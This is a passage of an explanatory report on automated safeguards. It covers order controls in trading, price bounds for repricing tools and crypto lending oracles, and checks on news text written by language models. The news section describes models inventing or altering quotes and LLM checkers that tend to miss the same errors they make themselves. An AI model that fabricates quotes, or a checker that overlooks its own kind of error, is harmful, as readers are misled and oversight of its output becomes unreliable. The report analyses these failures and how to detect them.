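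The system had a control against duplicate orders. In January 2021 the business had asked its technology staff to turn off some checks in the order router because another program made the same checks earlier in the chain. Because of a software bug, this also turned off the duplicate-order control and checks on price and volume. Citigroup's monitoring staff saw nothing because they relied on alerts from the control that was off.

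A second check late in the chain catches errors that arise after the first one. Knight Capital's loss came from having checks only in the earlier systems. An operator who wants to remove a duplicate check should keep the one closest to release.

### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews suggest that most trading firms now apply limits to orders before release, and that the weaknesses are in how firms set, connect and test those limits. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all ten had adequate controls on outgoing orders. At some firms, though, it was unclear who was responsible for a control, or compliance staff did not properly understand how it worked. Some tested their algorithms against too few market conditions. The FCA required two firms to give formal assurances that they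 would improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

The finding that all ten were adequate deserves some caution, because the FCA relied on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings, and does not describe testing the controls. Knight's own assessment in 2011 also concluded that its controls satisfied the Market Access Rule.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, began a review in 2024 after a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had controls on outgoing orders, but their practices were often inconsistent and "not always robust".

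In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, lists common faults in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), but doesn't say how many firms had each one. Several resemble those at Knight or Citigroup. Some firms set limits too high for their kind of business. Others left certain types of order out of their price checks, much as Knight's price cap left out orders for the opening auction. Some relied on many separate controls without considering what a customer could send through all of them together. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* notes that ESMA expects checks to be cumulative, so that nobody can get around a limit by splitting an order into smaller ones.

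FINRA also found firms that raised limits temporarily and had no way to make sure they were lowered again. Citigroup had done this with a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price moved by 5%. It raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the error of May 2022. On another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit about 985 times in just over a year without approval, which they didn't know they needed. Software can prevent these problems by giving every temporary limit an expiry date and by blocking traders from changing limits without approval.

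CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* summarises the controls that EU rules require, including price bounds, caps on the value and volume of an order, a limit on the number of messages, and a throttle on repeated execution. The throttle disables an algorithm after it has run a set number of times, until a person turns it back on. A throttle on SMARS could have stopped Power Peg within seconds, even without data on what customers had ordered. CMS adds that ESMA regards hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks.

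For soft blocks, FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. Applied literally to Citigroup's window, this would have required the trader to write more than 600 explanations, and the trader would surely have cancelled the order instead. But in ordinary use, a firm would first have to remove most of the false warnings, or its staff would paste in the same reason every time.

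ESMA's non-binding briefing recommends that firms consider retesting after a change to an algorithm's logic, to a limit or alert, or to an outside data feed, and it warns that small changes can add up to a large one. Knight changed Power Peg's logic when it moved the counter in 2005, and a retest could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped. ESMA also expects trading systems to handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. A monitor probably needs more capacity than that, because a runaway program may exceed any normal peak, and PMON fell behind when Knight needed it.

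FINRA published its next report on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), it also covers AI agents and suggests that firms give them no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

Firms should also test whether their hard blocks still work, as FINRA recommended in 2025. A simple test is to send an oversized order and a duplicate order through the router before each trading day, addressed to a dummy exchange in case the block fails. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, so the test orders should start where a trader would enter them and pass through every program on the way. A daily test like this would have revealed in January 2021 that the duplicate-order control was missing, about four months before a million orders got through because of it.

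## Setting bounds on automatic prices

If an online shop's software prices a £50 toy at a penny, the shop can lose its stock while filling every order correctly. Caps on the size and number of orders, like those Knight Capital lacked, don't help in that case. The price itself needs bounds, which are hard to choose because a price that looks absurd is occasionally right.

### How two pricing rules form a loop

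Repricing software sets a seller's price for an item by applying a rule to competitors' prices. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times description of rules that, for example, keep a price $1 below a rival's. More complex programs look for the price most likely to win a prominent place on the site.

If the rival also uses such software, each seller's price depends on the other's. Suppose one seller charges *a* times the rival's price, and the rival charges *b* times that seller's price. Each round of updates multiplies both prices by *a* × *b*, so a price that starts at *P* reaches *P* × (*ab*)ⁿ after *n* rounds. The price grows without limit if *ab* is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if *ab* is below 1.

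*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes a loop of the first kind from 2011. Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Used copies started at $35.54. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

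The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so the prices rose by almost 27% a day. At that rate, a $100 book would be priced at $1,078 after ten rounds, about $125,000 after 30 and about $23.4 million after 52. If the book did start near $100, the loop had been running for more than seven weeks when the price peaked on 18 April. Eisen's figures closely fit this growth rate. Early on, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds would bring that price to within $50 of the peak.

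Each seller's pricing rule made sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted its new copy to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a markup. Testing either program against a competitor's fixed price would have shown nothing wrong. A ceiling of ten times the price of the cheapest used copy, about $355, would have stopped the climb from $100 in the sixth round.

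On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97. That was again 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. Unless profnath had also changed its rule, the prices would have started climbing again the next day.

An overpriced book doesn't sell, but a pricing loop that runs downwards can sell off a seller's stock for almost nothing. If two sellers of a £20 item each charge 5% less than the other, each round multiplies the price by 0.9025 (0.95 × 0.95), and it reaches a penny after about 75 rounds. The sellers have more than ten weeks to notice if there is one round a day, but only an hour and a quarter if there is one a minute. Rules that subtract a fixed amount have the same effect. If both sellers stay $1 below each other, a $100 price falls to zero in 50 rounds.

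Such a loop ends if even one seller has a *floor*, the lowest price its software may set. If one of the two sellers above has a floor of £12, that seller's price stops falling at £12 and the other's settles 5% lower, at £11.40. But the second seller has no floor of its own, so it loses this protection when its rival sells out.

### Goods at one penny

Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday 12 December 2014, some goods on Amazon's UK site went on sale for as little as 1p. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that the goods belonged to independent sellers who used RepricerExpress, a repricing tool whose website called it "risk free and safe in every way".

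The cause is not entirely clear. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop, while Channel 4 News says only that the goods became available at minimum prices. A loop of 5% cuts would have had to run more than once a minute to take a £20 item down to a penny within the hour. A fault that set the lowest permitted price directly seems at least as likely.

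Amazon cancelled the "vast majority" of the purchases, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014). The loss fell on sellers whose goods had already shipped, as EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* explains. A video games retailer told Channel 4 News that it had shipped goods worth £10,990.78, and another merchant claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours. The head of RepricerExpress said that restoring the old prices took a few more hours, when it was possible, and that Amazon would not penalise the sellers' accounts (quoted in Bold, 2014).

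A seller's losses depended on how fast the warehouse dispatched orders. A seller could hold any order priced below cost for an hour before dispatch, which would delay almost no genuine sales. A seller's price floor, like a trading firm's order limits, belongs in a separate check just before each price goes to the marketplace.

### Prices that trigger forced sales

Cancelling an order is much harder on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries nobody can normally reverse. Lending programs there, called protocols, hold a borrower's *collateral*, the assets that secure a loan. If the collateral's value falls too close to the debt, the protocol allows a *liquidation*, in which anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral of equal value plus a bonus. Bots monitor loans constantly for this opportunity, and the borrower cannot appeal before the collateral is taken.

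A protocol cannot look up a market price by itself, so it reads one from an *oracle*, a data feed that puts outside information on the blockchain. If the oracle's price is too low, bots can seize collateral from solvent borrowers, and if it is too high, people can deposit something nearly worthless and borrow real money against it.

Both kinds of error affected the lending protocol Moonwell within four months. On 4 November 2025 an oracle priced one token of wrsETH, a form of the cryptocurrency ether that earns rewards, at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. An attacker began borrowing against the false price within 30 seconds, and Moonwell was left with almost $3.7 million of unpaid loans, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*.

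The second error was a missing multiplication. Another reward-earning token, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 ether, or roughly $2,200. To get its dollar price, the oracle had to multiply 1.12 by the price of ether. Rekt's *Moonwell* recounts that after an update on 15 February 2026, the oracle skipped this step and priced cbETH at $1.12. This was a unit error like the one in the Associated Press's Netflix story, but it put money directly at risk.

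A borrower with 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, might have owed $10,000. At the false price, the 10 cbETH was worth $11.20, so a bot could repay about $11 of the debt and take all the collateral. The borrower would lose $22,000 of cbETH, and almost the whole debt would have no collateral. Bots seized 1,096 cbETH this way. Other people borrowed cbETH at the false price, and Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million of unpaid loans.

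Risk managers at Anthias Labs noticed the false price within four minutes and cut the cbETH borrowing limit to almost nothing, which stopped new borrowing but not the liquidations. CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) attributes the faulty setup to a change that Moonwell's voters had approved. Correcting it took five days because it required another vote and a compulsory wait. Such waits give users time to leave if they dislike a change, but this one kept the false price in force.

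MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026) puts borrowers' net losses at about $2.68 million. This is more than the value of 1,096 cbETH, probably because the plan covers liquidations up to 18 February. Moonwell proposed to pay $310,000 immediately and the rest out of future income.

Nobody had written a test for an implausible price. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had helped write the update, another AI tool and human reviewers had checked it, and 99.1% of votes cast were in favour. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed the AI later softened that view and said senior developers could have made the same mistake. The auditor still criticised the testing, which seems more at fault than the AI. A single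 line of code comparing the new price with the old one would have caught a 99.9% fall.

### A price cap that caused liquidations

The lending protocol Aave did have a bound, and on 10 March 2026 the bound itself produced the false price. It applied to wstETH, another reward-earning token, whose value in ether rises by less than a tenth of a percent a week. Because a sudden jump would suggest manipulation, Aave caps the rate it will accept:

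maximum rate = reference rate × (1 + yearly growth limit × years since the reference date)

The reference rate and date need regular updates. As a further precaution, the software could limit increases in the reference rate to 3% every three days.

Nobody had updated the reference rate for over a year, and it stood at 1.1572. Chaos Labs ran the updates, and its *Post-Mortem* explains that the program was set to enter 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. The step limit allowed only 1.1919. The date had no such limit, so the program set it to seven days earlier. The formula then added one week's growth to a rate that was far too low, producing a cap of 1.1939. The true rate was about 1.229, so Aave undervalued wstETH by about 2.85%.

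That was enough to liquidate borrowers with less than about 3% to spare. Bots bought 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, from 34 accounts. The bots also repaid the borrowers' debts, so the borrowers lost much less than $26 million. About 499 ether, or roughly $1 million, went to liquidators and fees. Aave recovered part of it, and Chaos Labs said Aave's treasury would cover the rest.

Raising the rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282 would have taken three permitted steps over six days. In the meantime, the program should have paired the rate it could enter, 1.1919, with a reference date when that was the true rate. Judging by wstETH's usual growth, that was about ten months earlier. With that date, the formula would have allowed far more growth, and the cap would have stayed above the true rate.

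Chaos Labs maintained that neither the cap nor its own program had a design flaw. *Post-Mortem*, by LlamaRisk, another firm that advises Aave, blames the program because the system's 3% limit was known and fixed. LlamaRisk has the stronger case, since this was the program's first update and a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have shown the cap falling below the current rate. Rekt's *Aave* adds that no person reviewed the update and that it took effect within one block, the batch in which a blockchain records transactions.

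In a follow-up, Chaos Labs promised a check that rejects any cap below the current rate plus some room for growth, and said that people would intervene when a correction needed too many steps. It also promised to test its software on long-neglected values, which had never occurred in normal operation.

### The October 2025 liquidations on Binance

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, also lends to traders and automatically sells their collateral if its value drops too far. On 10 October 2025, US President Donald Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Binance says the market reached its lowest point at about 21:20 Coordinated Universal Time. After 21:36, three tokens collapsed on Binance. USDe, which is meant to be worth a dollar, fell below $0.66, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs,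 covering user losses* (2025). WBETH and BNSOL, which people can redeem for the cryptocurrencies ether and SOL, briefly traded 80 to 90% below the value of those assets, according to Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*.

Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 Seconds* reports that USDe stayed within 0.3% of a dollar on two other trading venues. But Binance valued its customers' collateral mostly using prices from its own thinly traded market.

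Both components of the reference price for WBETH came from trading on Binance. A notice from Binance (2025) shows that 80% of the price came from trading WBETH against ether and 20% from trading it against a dollar-linked token. When buyers left the exchange, both components failed together, as in the common-cause failures among seismic stations.

Binance had already decided to replace these market prices with the rate at which it redeems the tokens. It published the plan on 6 October, four days before the crash, and put it into effect on 11 October, about 16 hours after the false prices ended. Its futures contracts already used a reference price that excludes or discounts abnormal prices, according to Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025), but collateral apparently did not have the same protection.

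Binance paid about $283 million to customers who lost collateral to the false prices. It denies that its faults caused the crash, pointing out that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before them (Cryptonewz, *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure*, 2026). That timing supports Binance's claim that the faults didn't start the crash, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining liquidations would have happened at correct prices.

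### What each bound stops

The table applies five common safeguards to the four price errors. The settings are only illustrations, and other settings would change some results.

| Safeguard | cbETH at $1.12 | wrsETH at 1.65 million ether | USDe at $0.65 | wstETH 2.85% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor and ceiling at half and twice the usual price | Blocks it | Blocks it | Misses it | Misses it |
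| No more than 10% change an hour | Delays it | Delays it | Limits the fall to 10% | Misses it |
| Median of three exchanges | Misses it | Blocks it if two are right | Blocks it | Misses it |
| Average over 30 minutes | Delays it | Misses it | Limits the fall to about 10% | Delays it |
| Pause if a second source differs by 2% | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |

A floor and a ceiling on the price need no outside data and stop the largest errors, but someone has to keep adjusting them as prices move. If the software uses the floor price whenever the reported price falls below it, it will overvalue the collateral in a real crash for as long as the price stays below the floor. It is safer to refuse new loans when a price crosses either limit until a person has checked the price.

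Aave had gone further with USDe and fixed its price to that of another dollar-linked token, according to Protos' *How Binance's USDe 'depeg' cost the exchange millions*. That spared its borrowers in October. But if USDe had really lost a third of its value for good, anyone could have bought it at 65 cents, deposited it as collateral valued at a dollar, borrowed perhaps 90 cents and never repaid. The protocol would have lost 25 cents on each token.

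Limiting the size of each price change delays the effect of an error, which helps only if someone can act in that time. With a 10% hourly limit, the cbETH price would have taken 72 hours to fall from $2,200 to $1.12, but Moonwell took five days to correct it. A feedback loop that raises a price slowly can also stay within the limit. With a 10% daily limit, the price of *The Making of a Fly* would still have risen from $100 to about $14,000 in 52 days. After an error, the same limit slows the return to the true price unless a person can override it.

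The *median* is the middle value when the prices are in order. If three exchanges report $0.65, $1.00 and $1.00, the median is $1.00, whereas the average is $0.88. The median fails if most of the sources share a fault. An analyst in a thread that OKX carried suspected that the wrsETH oracle had relied on trading pools with hardly any money left in them, and concluded that "more nodes ≠ more security". A median would not have stopped Moonwell's error in February either. Three exchanges would have correctly reported that cbETH was worth 1.12 ether, but the error arose after the data had come in, as did the one behind Japan's magnitude 9.9 alert.

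Averaging prices over time reduces the effect of a brief price swing. If USDe trades at $0.65 for nine minutes and at $1.00 for the other 21, the half-hour average is about $0.90. But a large enough error still distorts the average. One minute at 1.65 million ether raises it to 55,000 ether. A half-hour average would also have done little for WBETH, since the false prices on Binance lasted about 39 minutes. In a real crash, the average falls more slowly than the market price, so the lender sells collateral too late.

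Pausing when two sources disagree is the only one of the five that would have caught all four errors, if the second source was independent and correctly set up. It is also the easiest to trigger by accident. Prices on different exchanges diverge in almost every severe crash because traders can't move money between them fast enough. On 10 October, congestion on Ethereum, the blockchain that ether runs on, slowed those transfers. Pausing at a 2% difference would then stop liquidations when the lender most needs them. An attacker who can distort one source could also pause the system deliberately.

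Chaos Labs raised a related objection when Aave's users asked for a pause on liquidations if the accepted rate suddenly dropped. The cap on wstETH holds the accepted rate below a manipulated market rate, so a rule that treats every such gap as an error could disable the protection during an attack. That is a good reason not to pause automatically on every gap, but it doesn't justify letting an update lower the cap below the current rate unchecked, the narrower problem Aave had in March.

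### When a real crash looks like an error

People disagree about whether software should act on prices like those of October. The investor Haseeb Qureshi, quoted in The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, wrote that "good liquidation mechanisms don't trigger on flash crashes." Galaxy, an investment firm that has a stake in Binance, argues that if nobody is buying, the low price is the real one, and that traders who borrowed knew the rules. In its view, valuing a token at its redemption rate only replaces one risk with another, because the issuer might fail and stop redeeming.

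Both positions depend on whether the owner could have got more than the quoted price. In October, holders of USDe could still redeem it at its issuer, Ethena, or sell it for about a dollar elsewhere, so $0.65 was a poor measure of its value. If redemption had stopped and every exchange had shown the same fall, the low price would have been the best estimate available. Software can check both conditions, but in a fast crash it may get the results late.

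Suppose a borrower owes $75 against collateral worth $100, and the feed suddenly reports $80. The protocol can liquidate at once or wait ten minutes for confirmation. If the price is false, a liquidation with a 5% bonus costs the borrower about $23, because the bot repays $75 and takes collateral really worth about $98. If the price is true and falls to $70 during the wait, the lender loses $5. With *q* as the chance that the price is false, waiting is better when

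*q* × 23 > (1 − *q*) × 5

which is true if *q* is above about 18%. A feed that has been reliable for years will be below that on an ordinary day. When the fall appears on only one exchange, *q* is probably far above it.

The lender bears the $5 loss and the borrower bears the $23 loss, so a lender that counts only its own losses will never wait. Binance took on the larger loss when it decided to compensate its customers. According to AMBCrypto, the exchange has since tightened the limits on how far its reference prices may deviate and started using prices from other exchanges.

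## Checking text written by a language model before it is published

Software can test a price or a date against a limit, but most of a news story is words, which can't be tested that way. Quakebot's template had blanks for the magnitude, place and time, with fixed words around them. The story was right if the data was right and in the expected units. A language model also writes the surrounding words, so it can turn correct data into a false sentence.

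In late 2024 a feature on Apple's phones shortened a New York Times headline about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "Netanyahu arrested". According to the programmer Willison (2024), Ken Schwencke, who had built Quakebot, caught the mistake. The name was right, the news was recent and there was no number to test, so checks on dates, units and ranges would have missed the error.

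Templates are also easier to test than language models. A programmer can read every sentence a template might produce before the template goes live. A model may word the same facts differently each time, so one correct story is only weak evidence that the next will be correct.

### Apple's summaries under the BBC's name

The Apple feature condensed notifications from other companies' apps. In December 2024 it sent some BBC readers a false alert that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The alert seemed to come from the BBC's own app, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes another alert under the BBC's name, which said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final when it had not yet been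 played. A third alert identified Rafael Nadal as a Brazilian tennis player who had come out as gay, but the original story was about a different player, according to ChannelNews' *Apple’s Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended*.

The BBC complained in December. Apple responded in January by promising to make the role of AI clearer, and after more criticism it switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Willison wrote about the Mangione alert on 14 December and noted the planned shutdown on 16 January, so the feature ran for about a month after its errors became public. It is unclear how many people saw the false alerts. The summaries were optional and worked only on the latest iPhones.

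The BBC's editors could not have prevented this, because the error arose after they had released a correct headline. Willison understood that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone, with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). If so, the BBC could learn of a false summary only when a reader sent in a picture of it, and the same was probably true of Apple.

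Apple planned to bring the summaries back in italics, with a warning that the feature was unfinished and a way to turn it off for each app, according to Silicon Republic. Readers could tell from such a label that a machine wrote "Netanyahu arrested", but they would have to open the story to find out that the statement was false, so the summary would save them no time. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature kept off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, but newsrooms don't meet that standard either.

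### The Washington Post's podcasts

On 10 December 2025 the Washington Post announced Your Personal Podcast, which turned its journalism into a personal audio briefing for each app user. Staff soon found mispronounced words, misattributed and invented quotes, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the paper's own. The internal protest began within 48 hours of the launch, according to the Daily Beast's *Washington Post Triggers Revolt With Humiliating AI Blunder*.

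The Post had known about the problem. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reported from the Post's own review that between 68% and 84% of scripts failed in three rounds of internal testing. Testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so these figures overstate the share with serious errors. But even if half the failures were precautionary, about a third of scripts would still have been unpublishable, and a daily listener would have heard two or three of them a week.

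The review concluded that more small changes to the model's instructions were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended a release, with a label that warned of errors. The Post kept the podcasts running despite the protests. *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that a spokesperson told TheWrap that products are built this way and that this one was "currently in Beta". But the Post had less reason to try an unfinished product on real users, because it had already measured how the product would perform.

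Personalized scripts also make errors harder to find. If every listener hears a different script, an invented quote may reach only one person, who cannot tell that it is invented. Each error does less harm than it would on the front page, but an editor may never learn of it.

### How often models get the news wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers to 30 common questions. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced the answers in May and June 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash.

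The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of answers. The EBU was still citing that figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). But the 45% figure is a poor guide for a publisher that uses a model to summarise its own articles, because the most common problem was sourcing, such as a link that didn't support the claim. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quote, 12% had a significant error in the quote.

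Some of these errors appeared in answers that cited a correct source and referred to the right people. A BBC story quoted a union leader as saying that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity changed this to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" and left it in quotation marks. ChatGPT said that the police had reopened a murder case after a court cleared the convicted man, but according to the BBC story it cited, the new investigation had begun during his appeal.

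Newer models seem to do better. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC stories (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answered more than 90% correctly, GPT-5 answered 85%, and the older GPT-4o mini answered 69%. On a separate day the researchers removed the answer options, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

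More than 70% of the errors in the main test came from finding the wrong source or none. A publisher that gives the model the article avoids most of those. Excluding malformed answers, the remaining kinds of error account for 289 of the 12,600 answers, or about 2.3%. That is probably the most relevant figure for such a publisher, but it is rough. AI judges sorted the errors and agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of them, and the test had models choose from five options, which is easier than writing a paragraph.

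Models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% when a question contained a subtle false premise. An automatic pipeline can easily introduce a false premise. If a program prompts a model for 200 words on this morning's earthquake when there was no earthquake, the model may well write the report anyway.

A chatbot's test score may not carry over to the same company's other products. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, August 2026) reports a test using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The answers were mostly reliable, but some presented outdated facts as current.

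The length and difficulty of the source also affect how often models add unsupported material. On an older test by the software company Vectara, the best models did this in fewer than 1% of summaries in August 2025. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports a rate of about 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a newer, harder test. The rate was higher because the articles had changed, so a publisher whose articles differ from both sets will have to measure its own rate.

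### Comparing a draft with its source

Quotes are the easiest thing to check. Software can search the source for every passage in quotation marks and hold the draft if the exact words aren't there. This would have stopped Perplexity's misquote of the union leader. The check rejects few good drafts, since quotes should be exact anyway, but it will wrongly hold drafts with translated quotes. It also misses accurate quotes attributed to the wrong person. For example, ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal to President Zelensky, and the words were in the source.

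A similar check requires every name, number and date in the draft to appear in the source. It would have caught the Nadal alert, provided that the story about the other player didn't mention Nadal, but it would have passed "Netanyahu arrested" because Netanyahu's name was in the source. The software has to allow for rounding and for numbers written as words, so that "$26 million" matches 26.3 million and "seven" matches 7.

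To catch an error like "Netanyahu arrested", the software has to split the draft into single statements and check whether the source supports each one. "Netanyahu arrested" means that somebody has arrested him, while the source says only that a court wants him arrested. *CHI* (2026), a paper on scoring summaries, traces this approach to FActScore, a 2023 system that split biographies into single facts and looked for each in Wikipedia. The paper also argues for counting errors in names, relations and numbers separately, since a single overall score doesn't show an operator which kind to fix.

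The comparison itself usually falls to another language model. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, gave this job to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using news summaries that people had already labelled as supported or not. Where the label and the two models did not all agree, two of the researchers reviewed the case. Their breakdown for a set of 235 summaries is detailed enough to work out both kinds of error:

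| | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries missed, out of 132 | 22 (17%) | 8 (6%) | 5 (4%) |
| Sound summaries rejected, out of 103 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

These rates probably make the models look better than they are. The reviewers saw each model's reasons before deciding, the models' verdicts counted as votes when the reviewers couldn't agree, and nobody re-examined the summaries where the label and both models had agreed from the start.

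*Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several models' judgments of 492 sentences from summaries with a person's judgments. The best model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, on up to 29%. Errors accumulate over a summary, so if a checker wrongly rejects one sound sentence in ten, a sound summary of five sentences has only a 59% chance of passing.

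Very small checkers take little compute but raise many false alarms. *TrueBrief* (2026) reports a detector with 1.5 billion parameters that caught 79% of faulty summaries, but only 31% of the summaries it flagged were faulty. If a fifth of the test summaries were faulty, it must have flagged about 44% of the sound ones.

Suppose a newsroom's model writes 1,000 drafts and 20 contain an error. A checker with Gemini's rates from the table would flag about 19 of the 20, plus ten sound drafts. An editor who spends three minutes on each flagged draft would finish in an hour and a half. The small detector would flag about 16 of the 20 and some 430 sound drafts, and the editor would need 22 hours to read them all.

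### When the checker makes the writer's mistake

If the two models in the table missed errors independently of each other, both would miss about 1% of the faulty summaries (17% of 6%), or one or two of the 132. Instead, both missed the same five. Five is too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result fits with other evidence that models tend to fail on the same items.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when one model graded another's answers, it marked a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same wrong answer itself. Graders therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, and some gave especially inflated scores to models from their own provider.

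This suggests getting the checker from a different company than the model that wrote the text, but that may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. It compared preferences between answers, while the paper discussed before it compared factual answers, so that earlier paper is perhaps the better guide for a fact-checker. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a commercial judge of a different kind. Part of that overlap may come from unclear marking rules or disagreement among the human raters, which would make any two judges look wrong in the same places.

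A simple test can show whether a checker favours its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a paper on questions about medical images, collected answers already known to be wrong, hid which model had written each, and compared how often a checker accepted its own errors with how often it accepted other models'. A newsroom could do the same with a few hundred faulty drafts from two or three candidate models, then choose the pair of writing and checking models with the fewest errors that both miss.

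Exact matching of quotes and numbers doesn't have this problem, because a string comparison shares no training data with the model that wrote the text. It detects a changed figure however natural the sentence sounds, so it makes sense to run it even when a much more capable model checks the draft afterwards.

### What to publish when a draft fails

Rejecting a draft does little harm if there is something else to publish. Apple's feature could have shown the BBC's own headline, which was already on the phone. A false rejection would have made the notification slightly longer, so even a checker that rejected 44% of sound summaries might have been worth using, if the phone could run it. The Post could have had a synthetic voice read out the article, and a publisher can use a template for an earthquake story.

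Where there is no substitute, a strict rule can withhold a great deal of true text. The start-up Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches for the New York Times and judged 85% of the AI summaries correct when Google used Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. But the linked pages failed to confirm 37% of the correct answers in the first case and 56% in the second. If Google had withheld every answer that its links didn't support, the share of searches with a correct answer would have been about 54% with the older model and only 40% with the newer one. (Google said the study had "serious holes".)

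A publisher can avoid many errors by choosing the source first and telling the model to use nothing else. If links are added afterwards, the software has to read each linked page and compare it with the claim, because Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right.

Even a perfect comparison of a draft with its source shows only that the two match. Copilot told a BBC tester that a bird flu vaccine trial was underway in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006 that did report one. A limit on the age of the source would have caught this error, so text from a model still needs the date checks that Quakebot lacked.

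### Labels and the comparison with human error

Apple and the Post both relied on labels to deal with the remaining errors. The EU's disclosure rule may require only a label from a publisher, but a label does little to protect the organisation whose name is on the story. In a BBC survey cited by the EBU, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Apple could therefore damage the BBC's reputation with little harm to its own, which may be part of why it took a month to act.

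Developers can reasonably object that people make mistakes too. The EBU accepts that all media organisations occasionally make the same kinds of errors, and argues that they have ways to find and correct them. It did not measure how often media organisations make these errors. The Associated Press estimated that about 7% of its earnings stories contained errors before automation. That is well below the 20% of AI answers with significant inaccuracies, but the two figures cover different kinds of text and count different things as errors.

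A newsroom can make a fairer comparison itself by having editors grade 200 staff summaries and 200 model summaries of the same articles against the source, without knowing which are which. If the model's error rate is a third of the staff's, refusing to use it until it carries no risk would mean publishing the less accurate summaries. Labelling the product a beta would not protect people whose words it changes if its error rate is three times the staff's.

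## Limiting how far an error spreads before anyone notices

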